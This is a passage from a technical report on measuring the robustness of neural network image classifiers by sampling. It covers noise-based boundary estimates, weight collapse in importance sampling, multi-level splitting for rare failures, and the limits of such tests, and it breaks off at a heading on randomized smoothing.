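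The boundary may curve only very gently. Suppose the image is 1 unit inside a wrong-label region shaped like a ball of radius 50,000. A random step of length 500 runs almost parallel to the boundary, which curves away by 500²/(2 × 50,000) = 2.5 units over that length. With SATYA's 154,587 input values, about 88% of the samples would land outside the region. On a plot covering only a few units around the image, the same boundary would look straight.

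### Errors that 20 million random tests missed

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task in which the data and the correct answers are known exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new random ones.

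Projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that uses the network's gradients, did find errors. It repeatedly moves a point in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and then returns it to the permitted set, here the sphere. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, PGD found errors an average of 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors lay on the same sphere as the training data, so they were valid inputs for the task.

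Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this task. If a fraction μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Errors of a given total size are farthest from most points when they form a single cap. But in high dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, where most of the points are. With d = 500, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 in 100 and 0.23 for 1 in 10 million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only a little more than doubles the distance to them.

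A simpler network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid, learned the task perfectly from 50 million examples, so high dimension did not make errors inevitable. When trained on only a million examples, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but 325 of the 500 numbers that describe the ellipsoid were outside the correct range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, so a tester would need to sample about 10²⁰ points to expect one error. A tester who can read the weights could find the fault by checking the 500 numbers.

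Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors at one end of the direction in which digits vary most. This set covers 1% of the images but lies 6.59 away from them on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of digits would therefore allow errors to be about five times as far away at a similar error rate, and nothing comparable to the sphere theorem forces the network's errors to be so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the spheres as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

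### Can errors in noise reveal the nearest failure?

If the boundary is flat, a tester can use the formula for Gaussian noise in reverse. When a fraction μ of noisy copies fail, the nearest failure is at distance

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The tester can increase the noise until failures are common enough to count, then calculate how close the boundary must be, without having to hit the nearest failure. Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%, which puts the nearest failure 0.23 from the input. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is closer than that, at 0.17. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a typical copy is at 5.54, 24 times as far away as the nearest failure.

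They tested the relationship on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used it to predict the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. For most images, the prediction was close to the distance of the nearest error that PGD found. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

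Counting errors of one wrong class gives an estimate of the distance to that class alone, and another boundary may be much closer. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" under noise with σ = 0.08. The copies were about 31 away from the photograph, but the formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the network classified the image as an "indri", a kind of lemur.

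The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result that holds for a boundary of any shape. If 1% of the noisy copies fail, at least half of all the copies lie within 2.33σ of a failure. A flat boundary is the most robust arrangement possible for a given failure rate, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured came close to that limit. But the guarantee covers the noisy copies, not the original image. In principle, all the failures could lie far from the original and still be close to most of the copies.

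The flat-boundary estimate also has a known exception. Training a digit classifier to resist attacks made it more robust to small deliberate changes but not to Gaussian noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to its boundary not being flat. For such a network, using the failure rate in noise to estimate the distance to the nearest failure would give too small a distance.

Sampling can also expose failures that a gradient-based search misses. Several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had appeared to stop attacks. Other researchers then showed that these defences mainly disrupted the gradients that attacks rely on and left the errors in place. Ford and colleagues later tested the defences in Gaussian noise and found that none improved performance. A noise test doesn't use gradients, so it would have raised doubts about the defences from the start.

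### Training for the average and for the worst case

Noise-based training uses randomly perturbed examples, while adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each example and trains the network to classify the result correctly. If errors under random noise and under deliberate attack involve the same boundary, training against one should help with the other. PRBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests how far this holds across 229 models, 7 datasets and 10 network designs.

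The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns show how often a correct decision stays correct when every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1) changes by a random amount up to the stated limit. The last column shows accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based search.

| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under attack |
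|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.00% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.02% |
| Noise, with emphasis on the worst samples | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.18% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.34% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 50.84% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 47.39% |

Training with uniform noise cut the failure rate under small noise from 2.36% to 0.88%, but it provided almost no protection against the attack. The flat-boundary formula suggests why. For a single image, the same reduction requires moving the boundary only about 20% further away, from 0.034 to 0.041. An attacker who may change each of the 3,072 values by 0.03 can move the image by up to 1.66. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away in the worst direction that the search can find, which also helps against random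 noise.

The type of training noise also matters. Under uniform noise of up to 0.12, a network trained with Gaussian noise kept 85.32% of its correct decisions, while one trained with uniform noise kept 70.48%. Both were well below the 94.85% from PGD training.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally produces average-case robustness as a by-product, and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The table supports this only partly, because the noise columns leave out images that the network misclassified without noise. Multiplying each noise figure by the network's accuracy without noise gives a rough accuracy for all test images. By this estimate, the network trained on uniform noise gets about 93% right under noise of up to 0.03, compared with about 84% for the PGD-trained network. Under noise of up to 0.12, the figures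 are about 66% and 80%. Someone who expects only mild random noise would do better with noise-based training, which is also ten times faster per pass through the data.

Accuracy under attack depends on how strong the attack's search is. The network trained with emphasis on the worst noise samples had an accuracy of 33.45% under a 20-step PGD attack, which could be mistaken for moderate robustness, but 0.00% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

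## Which theorem stands behind the claim of exponential difficulty?

Jha and colleagues support their claim with one citation, *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, by Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), a paper on the mathematics of weather forecasting. It proves that one kind of weighted sampling breaks down in high dimensions unless the number of samples grows roughly exponentially. The theorem doesn't apply to a plain conformance estimate, which has no weights. In the published conference reviews of Jha and colleagues' paper, no reviewer questioned the claim or the citation, and one called the difficulty of sampling "a fine motivation" for using attributions.

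### Importance sampling and its weights

Importance sampling uses samples from one distribution, the proposal q, to estimate an average over another, the target p. Each sample gets a weight that corrects for how often the proposal produces it compared with the target:

$$w_i = \frac{p(x_i)/q(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(x_j)/q(x_j)}.$$

The estimate is then the weighted average of the results. Suppose a tester perturbs a photograph mildly in half the samples and strongly in the rest. The classifier keeps its decision on 99% of the mild samples and 60% of the strong ones, so the unweighted average is 0.795. If only 10% of perturbations in actual use are strong, each strong sample should count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times and each mild one 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times. The weighted average is 0.951, which is the conformance in actual use.

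A particle filter applies the same idea to forecasting. Forecasters run a weather model from many slightly different starting states, called particles. They then weight each particle by how probable the new observations would be if that particle were the true state. The proposal is the old forecast, and the target is the forecast updated with the new data. In *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, Snyder shows this working well with two variables, one observation and 100 particles. Weather models can have more than a million variables, and forecasters can usually run far fewer particles than there are variables.

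### Why one sample takes nearly all the weight

If the d coordinates are independent, a sample's weight is a product of d factors, one for each coordinate. Its logarithm is therefore a sum of d terms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is approximately normal, with a mean proportional to d and a standard deviation proportional to √d. Before normalisation, the weight of sample i is roughly

$$\exp\{-(\mu d + \sigma\sqrt{d}\,Z_i)\},$$

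where Z_i is a standard normal variable and μ and σ are constants. The term μd is the same for every sample and cancels out, but the term with √d does not.

In Bengtsson and colleagues' main test problem, every coordinate of the state has a standard normal distribution, and the forecaster observes each one with standard normal noise. The variance of the log-weight then averages 2.5 per coordinate. With 10 coordinates, its standard deviation is 5, so a sample whose log-weight is one standard deviation higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. With 100 coordinates, it gets about 7 million times the weight.

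The largest weight is approximately

$$w_{\max} \approx \Big(1+\sum_{i\neq b} \exp\big[\sigma\sqrt{d}\,(Z_b-Z_i)\big]\Big)^{-1},$$

where b is the best-fitting sample, the one with the smallest Z, and the sum runs over all the others. As d grows, each term in the sum shrinks towards zero. Drawing more samples adds terms and makes the best few more similar, but this effect is slow. If n doesn't grow fast enough, the whole sum goes to zero and the largest weight goes to 1. This is weight collapse: the estimate depends almost entirely on one sample, no matter how many the forecaster drew.

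### How fast must the number of samples grow?

Bengtsson and colleagues prove that the weights collapse if log n / d^(1/3) tends to 0 as n and d grow, for a broad class of problems with independent, identically distributed coordinates. When both the forecast and the observation noise are Gaussian, they state that collapse occurs whenever log n / d tends to 0, but only outline the argument. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) gives a rigorous proof under the slightly stricter condition that (log n)(log d)/d tends to 0.

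If n is a fixed power of d, all these conditions hold, because log n grows only as fast as log d. So a forecaster's weights eventually collapse as d grows, even with d¹⁰ samples. Bengtsson and colleagues prove that the estimate in their Gaussian problem converges to the right answer if log n / d tends to infinity, that is, if n grows faster than exponentially in d.

Their simulations used 10, 50 and 100 dimensions and sample sizes of 316, about 17,700 and 100,000, which are the values of n = d^2.5 for those dimensions. They ran each of the nine combinations 400 times. The largest weight moved towards 1 as the dimension increased, both when the number of samples was fixed and when it grew as d^2.5.

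An earlier study of ocean currents had proposed heavy-tailed observation noise as a remedy because it penalises a poor fit less severely. Bengtsson and colleagues tested this using very heavy-tailed Cauchy noise in up to 400 dimensions with 3.2 million samples. The weights still collapsed, although more slowly in one of the two versions they tried.

A better proposal also reduces the problem but does not remove it. Snyder compared the standard proposal with one that takes the new observations into account, using 1,000 samples in 10, 40 and 160 dimensions. The second proposal did better in every case, but the largest weight still moved towards 1 as the dimension grew. With the standard proposal in 160 dimensions, the largest weight fell in the highest range of the histogram in more than 400 of 1,000 simulations.

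### The exp(KL) law

These theorems describe what happens as d goes to infinity and do not tell a tester how many samples a particular problem needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give a more direct answer using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the target is from the proposal:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = E_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

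The theorem is that about exp(KL) samples are both necessary and sufficient, where KL is the KL divergence of the target p from the proposal q. Multiplying exp(KL) by a factor of exp(a few s) gives enough samples, and dividing it by such a factor gives too few, where s is the typical fluctuation of log(p/q) among samples from the target. The intuition is that a typical sample from the target is about exp(KL) times as probable under the target as under the proposal, so a tester has to draw about that many proposal samples to get one that resembles the target.

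This law fits the simulations well. In the Gaussian test problem, the divergence averages 0.35 per coordinate, so exp(KL) is about 2^(d/2). This gives 32 samples in 10 dimensions, where Bengtsson and colleagues used 316; 34 million in 50 dimensions, where they used 17,700; and about 10¹⁵ in 100 dimensions, where they used 100,000. For 200 dimensions, it gives about 10³⁰. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) found by simulation that a similar 200-dimensional problem needs at least 10¹¹ samples. The lower figure probably reflects a less demanding standard of success.

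Suppose a tester has already run a classifier on neighbours with Gaussian noise and wants to know the conformance under slightly brighter noise, which raises the mean of every feature by 0.1 standard deviations. The divergence is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 for one feature and 0.005d for d independent features.

The table also gives a measure based on the effective sample size, which is the number of ordinary samples equivalent to a weighted set. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) review this quantity in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*. In this example, n weighted samples have an effective sample size of roughly n divided by exp(0.01d). The last column shows how many weighted samples are equivalent to 738 ordinary ones, the number that guarantees an error of at most 0.05 at 95% confidence.

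| Input dimension | KL divergence | exp(KL) | Weighted samples worth 738 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2,000 |
| 784 | 3.9 | 50 | 1.9 million |
| 3,072 | 15.4 | 4.7 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 150,528 | 753 | 10³²⁷ | 10⁶⁵⁷ |

The number of samples needed lies somewhere between the last two columns. Reweighting only starts to work at around exp(KL) samples, and a precise estimate takes more. The last column is based on the variance of the weights, a measure Chatterjee and Diaconis criticise because it often gives a far larger sample size than good performance requires. With 150,528 features, the fluctuation s is about 39, so a shift of one s in either direction changes the exp(KL) figure by 17 orders of magnitude. This uncertainty doesn't matter in practice for the photograph, because every number in the range is impossibly large.

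The weights can have infinite variance even when the KL divergence is small. This happens even with a single feature if the new noise is 1.5 times as wide as the old, which gives a KL divergence of only 0.22. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) makes the same point about rare events, where the mean squared error can be infinite while exp(KL) still gives a finite critical sample size.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using the samples to judge whether the estimate has converged. When the few samples that should carry most of the weight are missing, the variance computed from the rest can be small even though the estimate has not converged.

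### Does the theorem apply to a conformance check?

A tester who wants the conformance under a perturbation distribution D normally draws the neighbours from D itself. The proposal and the target are then the same, so the KL divergence is zero in any dimension, and the weights cannot collapse because they are all equal. The 738 samples are enough for the photograph with 150,528 values. If the tester also wants the conformance under the brighter noise, another 738 samples from that noise are enough, whereas reweighting samples from D would take roughly 10³²⁷ of them.

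One sentence in the cited paper may have encouraged the broader reading, but it is false as a general statement. Bengtsson and colleagues write that "Monte Carlo does not work if we wish to compute d-dimensional integrals" over distributions with independent coordinates. Taken alone, this would support Jha and colleagues, because conformance under independent noise on each pixel is such an integral. However, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an accurate estimate of any such probability, and Bengtsson and colleagues go on to limit the problem to cases where the proposal and the target barely overlap.

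Particle filters without weights provide further evidence that the weights cause the difficulty. In *How to Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister (2017) ran an ordinary, weighted particle filter on a simple linear problem with 10 to 50 dimensions. The number of particles had to grow exponentially with the dimension to delay weight collapse for a fixed length of time. They then tried a filter that steers the particles towards states consistent with the observations, so that an unweighted average is enough, and found no such exponential growth in their experiments.

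The theorem limits any conformance check that samples one neighbourhood and reweights the results to another in a single step. A tester might do this because each run of the classifier takes a lot of computation and old results are available, or because the target is easy to describe but hard to sample from. Jha and colleagues describe their ABC score as importance sampling, but they report a plain fraction without weights, so it is not a check of this kind.

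Even when reweighting is unavoidable, taking many small steps can remove the exponential growth in computation. Bickel and colleagues conjectured that this approach would need too many steps to be practical in very high-dimensional systems. Beskos, Crisan and Jasra later showed in *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions* (2011) that, for a class of such methods, a fixed number of samples n can keep the weights stable with computation proportional to nd². For the photograph, d² is about 23 billion, which is still large but far smaller than 10³²⁷.

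### Effective dimension

The number of coordinates is often a poor guide to whether weights will collapse. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) calls claims about the role of dimension "vacuous" unless "dimension" is precisely defined. With d independent and equally important coordinates, the number of samples needed is the number needed for one coordinate, raised to the power d. If later coordinates matter less and less, adding more of them may require very few extra samples.

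Bickel and colleagues make this precise for the Gaussian particle filter. For each independent direction j, let λ_j² be the variance of the forecast divided by the variance of the observation noise. When λ_j² is small, the samples all fit the observation about equally well in that direction, so the direction adds little to the differences between their weights. Bickel and colleagues define the effective dimension as the sum of the λ_j². If this sum stays finite as d goes to infinity, the weights do not collapse. If it grows without limit, they collapse unless n grows fast enough.

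The next table applies the exp(KL) law to three cases with 150,528 directions each. The last column uses the average divergence over possible observations.

| Importance of direction j (λ_j²) | Effective dimension | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every direction | 150,528 | 10^22,657 |
| 1/j | 12.5 | 388 |
| 1/j² | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Bickel and colleagues mention the second case as an example of very slow collapse. Fluctuations in the log-weights could raise its figure of 388 by a factor of 30 or more, but the total would still be only tens of thousands of samples. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) extends the idea to other models and proves error bounds that grow only polynomially with the dimension, and in some cases do not grow at all.

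This is the best theoretical support for the remedy that Jha and colleagues propose. Bengtsson and colleagues call dimension reduction the obvious response to weight collapse, and if only a few of an image's 150,528 values matter to a decision, a method that concentrates on them could greatly reduce the number of extra samples that reweighting requires. For example, suppose a classifier uses only 10 features. A tester who knows which 10 can leave the others out of the weights. For the brighter noise, this reduces the divergence from 753 to 0.05, and reweighting then requires almost no extra samples.

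But Bickel and colleagues' effective dimension measures how strongly the observations separate the samples in each direction, whereas attributions measure how strongly the classifier responds to each feature. Reweighting can therefore require many samples even when the classifier depends on a single direction. For example, the linear classifier that adds up the brightness of 2,500 pixels depends only on their sum, but the brighter noise moves that sum by five standard deviations. The divergence is 12.5 whether the tester computes it from all the pixels or from the sum alone, so reweighting takes about 270,000 samples.

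## Can rare failures be measured without millions of samples?

A tester can measure a failure probability of one in a million, or one in a trillion, with far fewer samples than counting failures directly would take, if each sample shows how close it came to failing. The main method is multi-level splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 to estimate how many particles get through a barrier. The method can miss failures completely if nothing in the samples indicates where they are.

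### How multi-level splitting works

Webb and colleagues applied splitting to neural networks. Each neighbour gets their logit-based score, s, which is negative while the decision holds and zero or more when it fails. The tester sets thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K that rise to L_K = 0, and writes the small failure probability as a product of larger ones:

$$P[s \ge 0] = P[s \ge L_1]\times P[s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1]\times\dots\times P[s \ge 0 \mid s \ge L_{K-1}].$$

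Suppose the tester draws 1,000 neighbours, and the top 100 score above −6. The first threshold is then −6, and the estimated probability of scoring above it is 0.1. The tester discards the other 900 and copies the remaining 100 at random until there are 1,000 again. To separate the duplicates, the tester moves each neighbour by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below −6. These steps form a Markov chain, in which each position depends only on the one before. After enough steps, the neighbours are a new set of samples from the perturbation distribution, restricted to scores above −6.

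The 100 highest-scoring samples in this new set might score above −4.5, which becomes the second threshold. If the sixth threshold is 0, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes 6,000 samples, and the last set also includes examples of failures.

If the samples at each level were independent, the typical error of this estimate would be about 23%. Direct sampling would need 18.5 million samples to match that error. The number of levels grows with log(1/p), where p is the failure probability, whereas the number of direct samples grows with 1/p, as *SCARCE* (2026) also notes.

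### How much computation does it save?

Six thousand samples take more than six thousand runs of the network, because every step of every Markov chain takes a run. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples per level and 1,000 steps per sample, which is 10 million runs per level. The table compares this with direct sampling of the same accuracy, assuming enough steps to make the samples independent.

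| Failure probability | Levels | Network runs with splitting | Network runs with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 6 | 60 million | 185 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 90 million | 120 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 12 | 120 million | 93 trillion |

For one-in-a-million failures, splitting with these settings reduces computation only about threefold. The reduction is large when failures are rarer or each sample takes fewer steps. Webb and colleagues found that, on a small network with six inputs, 100 steps worked about as well as 1,000 when each level kept the best 10% of samples.

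That network classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Formal verification had already shown that, of the 500 properties that come with it, 172 could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and returned zero for all 328. Direct sampling with 10 billion samples missed the 8 rarest violations. A typical run took 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with direct sampling.

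Webb and colleagues then moved to images, where they could check the results only for failures common enough to count directly.

| Images | Input dimension | Network | Time per estimate, splitting | Time per estimate, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | two hidden layers of 256 units | a few minutes | about 20 minutes (5 billion samples) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | two hidden layers of 256 units | a few minutes | about 20 minutes (5 billion samples) |
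| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | DenseNet, about 2 million parameters | 5 to 15 minutes | about an hour (5 million samples) |

Splitting and direct sampling agreed wherever both produced an estimate. For smaller perturbations, splitting still produced estimates of failure probabilities far below those direct sampling could measure, and these estimates followed a smooth curve. The smoothness is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affects the whole lower part of the curve.

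If no failure exists, the thresholds never reach zero, so the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. In one experiment, they set this minimum to e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) and tracked a digit classifier through 100 rounds of training against small perturbations. Training made the classifier more robust to pixel changes of up to 0.2, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 started to fall after about 20 rounds. A formal method they tried for comparison ran out of graphics card memory at both sizes.

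### Can two samples be enough?

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a yes-or-no test that needs far fewer runs. The tester keeps as few as two samples. In each round, they discard the one with the lower score, replace it with a copy of the other, and move the copy by a few dozen random steps that must keep its score above the discarded one. If the score reaches zero, the network fails the test. If it doesn't do so within a preset number of rounds, the tester concludes that the failure probability is below a chosen limit.

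With two samples and a 1% risk of wrongly passing a network, a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ takes 64 rounds and a limit of 10⁻³⁰ takes 167. At 40 steps per round, the 10⁻³⁰ test needs at most about 6,700 runs of the network. The risk is exactly 1% only if each moved copy is an independent sample, which would take infinitely many steps.

On ImageNet photographs, Tit and colleagues tested two networks against uniform noise, with a failure probability limit of 10⁻¹⁵. The tests averaged between 1,037 and 1,537 runs per image, depending on the network and noise size. Between 50% and 81% of the images passed. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ samples without a failure to support the same conclusion for one image.

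A comparison on digit images suggests that passing the splitting test is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks. DeepPoly, a formal method, proves that some images are robust but can fail to prove it for others that are. The splitting test never fails a robust image, but it can pass one that has rare failures.

| Largest change per pixel | Images that DeepPoly proved robust | Images that passed the splitting test |
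|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The true share of robust images lies between the two columns. For changes of up to 0.1, that leaves 63% of the images undecided. The splitting test shows only that their failures, if they have any, are probably rarer than 10⁻³⁵.

### Where input dimension comes back

Input dimension can affect how many steps the Markov chains need, even though it doesn't appear in the product of probabilities. If a chain takes too few steps, its samples stay close to the survivors they were copied from, and the estimate becomes inaccurate. Statisticians say a chain mixes well when its samples quickly stop depending on its starting point.

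A random step in a high-dimensional space rarely goes far in a useful direction, and a large step is usually rejected. In the standard theory, which treats the coordinates as independent, the number of steps a simple random walk needs is therefore proportional to the input dimension d. Going from a digit with 784 pixels to a photograph with 150,528 values would multiply the steps by 192. If the steps follow the gradient of the score, the number needed grows only as d^(1/3), so the same change would multiply it by about six.

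Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, built an estimator whose steps combine the gradient of the score with a random direction. Gradients require a smooth target, so the estimator replaces the hard thresholds with weights that are larger for neighbours closer to failing, and gradually makes these weights stricter. It needs access to the network's gradients, whereas ordinary splitting needs only the network's outputs.

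On a digit image with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, the gradient method's estimate stabilized with 10 steps per sample, while the splitting method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500. The reference estimate came from a much longer run of the gradient method, so it is not fully independent. With fewer steps, splitting gave failure probabilities that were too low, which makes a classifier look safer than it is. For a ResNet-18 on one ImageNet photograph, splitting gave an estimate of zero even with many samples and steps, although the gradient method found failures.

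Gradients are not the whole explanation for that zero. Tit and colleagues also ran a version of their own method with random steps, and it found failures on the same photograph, though with more scattered estimates. The choice of random step matters too. If the noise is Gaussian, the tester can propose

$$x' = \frac{x + s\,g}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},$$

where x is the current noise, g is fresh noise from the same distribution and s sets the size of the step. With a flat boundary, only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary affects whether the step is accepted, so the number of steps doesn't depend on d at all. Eshra (2025), in *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, uses moves of this type for engineering models that provide no gradients.

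None of these experiments isolates the effect of dimension. Webb and colleagues needed more steps for CIFAR-10 than for digit images, which have about a quarter as many input values, but the images and trained networks also differed. The theory suggests that the computation needed grows at most as a modest power of d, rather than exponentially.

### Extrapolating from the common cases

RoMA, the method of Levy and Katz, uses a normal distribution instead of Markov chains to estimate the probability of rare failures. The tester runs the network on 1,000 random neighbours and records the highest softmax confidence the network gives to a wrong class for each one. If these values are normally distributed, the tester can calculate the probability that a new neighbour's value will exceed a chosen threshold, even if none of the 1,000 did. Levy and Katz set the threshold at 60% because they assume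 a safety-critical system would warn its operator about less confident answers.

The values are usually not normally distributed. On CIFAR-10, they passed a test of normality for only 1,282 of 10,000 images. For the rest, RoMA applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises each value to a power chosen to make the distribution as close to normal as possible, and repeats the test. If the values fail again, RoMA returns no result. It returned a result for 82% of the queries in one experiment and 90% in another.

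The reported average failure probabilities ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. A direct count over the same 1,000 samples would measure rates like these reasonably well, so the experiments do not test the extrapolation on much rarer failures, where it would be most useful. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the threshold has to be six standard deviations above the mean, but 1,000 samples rarely reach much beyond three. The samples could also miss a separate pocket of failures, which would leave the curve unchanged. If 1 in 100,000 neighbours falls in such a pocket, there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 samples will.

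### When the thresholds lead the wrong way

Splitting of this kind, which engineers call subset simulation, follows the samples with the highest scores, so it works badly when the most important failures are in a direction where the score rises late. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed an example with only two features, both with standard normal noise. The system fails if the first feature exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first failure has a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and accounts for 99% of the total failure probability.

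The score rises slowly with the first feature until 3.5 and then steeply, but it rises steeply with the second feature until 2 and then slowly. When 1% of all perturbations pass the threshold, about 99% of those have a large second feature. Breitung used 500 samples per level and kept 50, so on average only 0.5 of the kept samples lie in the direction of the main failure region. If a run loses this region, its estimate of the failure probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, 110 times too low.

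Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, ran a method closely related to splitting on the same example 100 times. The estimates formed two clusters, one from runs that found the main region and one from runs that missed it. A tester who does a single run cannot tell which cluster the estimate belongs to. More samples per level would help here, since with 10,000, about ten would still be heading towards the main region. More samples would help much less in another of the paper's examples, where the score falls before it rises towards the nearest failure and almost no starting point leads there.

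Something similar may have happened with real networks. Tit and colleagues ran their two-sample test on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The test passed all 107 cases that a formal verifier had certified, but it also passed 9 that the verifier had not certified. Ten repeated runs gave the same answers. They count the 9 as errors and attribute them to failure probabilities below their limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. But these networks have only five inputs, so a failure region that small would span about 10⁻¹⁰ of the permitted range in each input, unless it were extremely thin in some direction. It seems at least as likely that the scores led the samples away from the failures.

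Two methods from 2026 are designed to keep the search from settling on one region. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, choose the intermediate levels so that samples remain in several directions. Kinnear and DiazDelaO run many separate chains and keep new ones out of regions that earlier chains have explored. They treat two points as belonging to different regions if the point halfway between them scores lower than both. They then fit a distribution to all the regions found, sample from it and correct with importance weights. Their method consistently avoided the bad runs on several test problems, but these came from engineering, not image classification. It also cannot find a failure region so small and isolated that no chain comes near it.

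Even a search that works perfectly can miss failures that exist. Webb and colleagues report zero for failure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and a failure region half as wide as a digit image's neighbourhood takes up only about 10⁻²³⁶ of it. They accept this limit and say their method may not suit cases with an effective adversary.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the score

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose finding every region where failures could occur before sampling. Their method uses abstract interpretation, a software verification technique that determines what a program could do over whole sets of inputs at once. The method goes backwards through the network's layers to produce a collection of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that together contain every failure, along with many inputs that do not fail. The tester then samples inside each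 polyhedron, uses importance weights to estimate how much of it fails, and adds up the results.

Every failure lies inside one of the polyhedra, so the search cannot miss a region of failures, as splitting can. If there are no polyhedra, that proves there are no failures. But the tester needs the network's weights and a known distribution of inputs, and a large network could produce very many polyhedra or very loose ones. If failures fill only a tiny part of a polyhedron, sampling inside it will again rarely find them. Mangal and colleagues had not yet finished implementing the method and reported no experiments. They also define a failure as a pair of nearby inputs whose outputs differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them, rather than as a changed decision.

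Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, go back to plain random sampling and use an exact binomial test, which needs no score, no Markov chain and no assumption about the shape of a distribution. For each test image, they ask whether the network misclassifies at most a fraction κ of random neighbours, with a probability α of a wrong conclusion. They then combine the results into a lower bound on the chance that the network correctly classifies a random neighbour of a random image:

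$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{q-\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

where q is the probability that an image passes.

The default for both κ and α is 10%. With these values, the bound is only 74% even if every image passes. With 1% for both, it rises to 97%. On CIFAR-10, the best bound was just over 90%, for a network trained on random noise with emphasis on the worst samples. Adversarial training with PGD reached slightly more than 80%. These results fit the PRBench figures for mild noise.

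These guarantees are about averages, and extending them to rare failures takes as many samples as before. By the 3/n rule, testing a κ of one in a million takes at least 3 million clean samples per image, or 30 billion for the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

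## Can a vote over noisy copies guarantee that nothing nearby changes the decision?

A vote over noisy copies can guarantee that no nearby change alters the vote's outcome, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the original classifier. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. By estimating the winning class's share of the vote, a tester can calculate a distance within which no change to the input alters the winner, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The number of samples doesn't depend on the input dimension, but on a photograph with 150,528 values, the guaranteed distance typically amounts to less than one brightness step per value.

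### From a share of the vote to a radius

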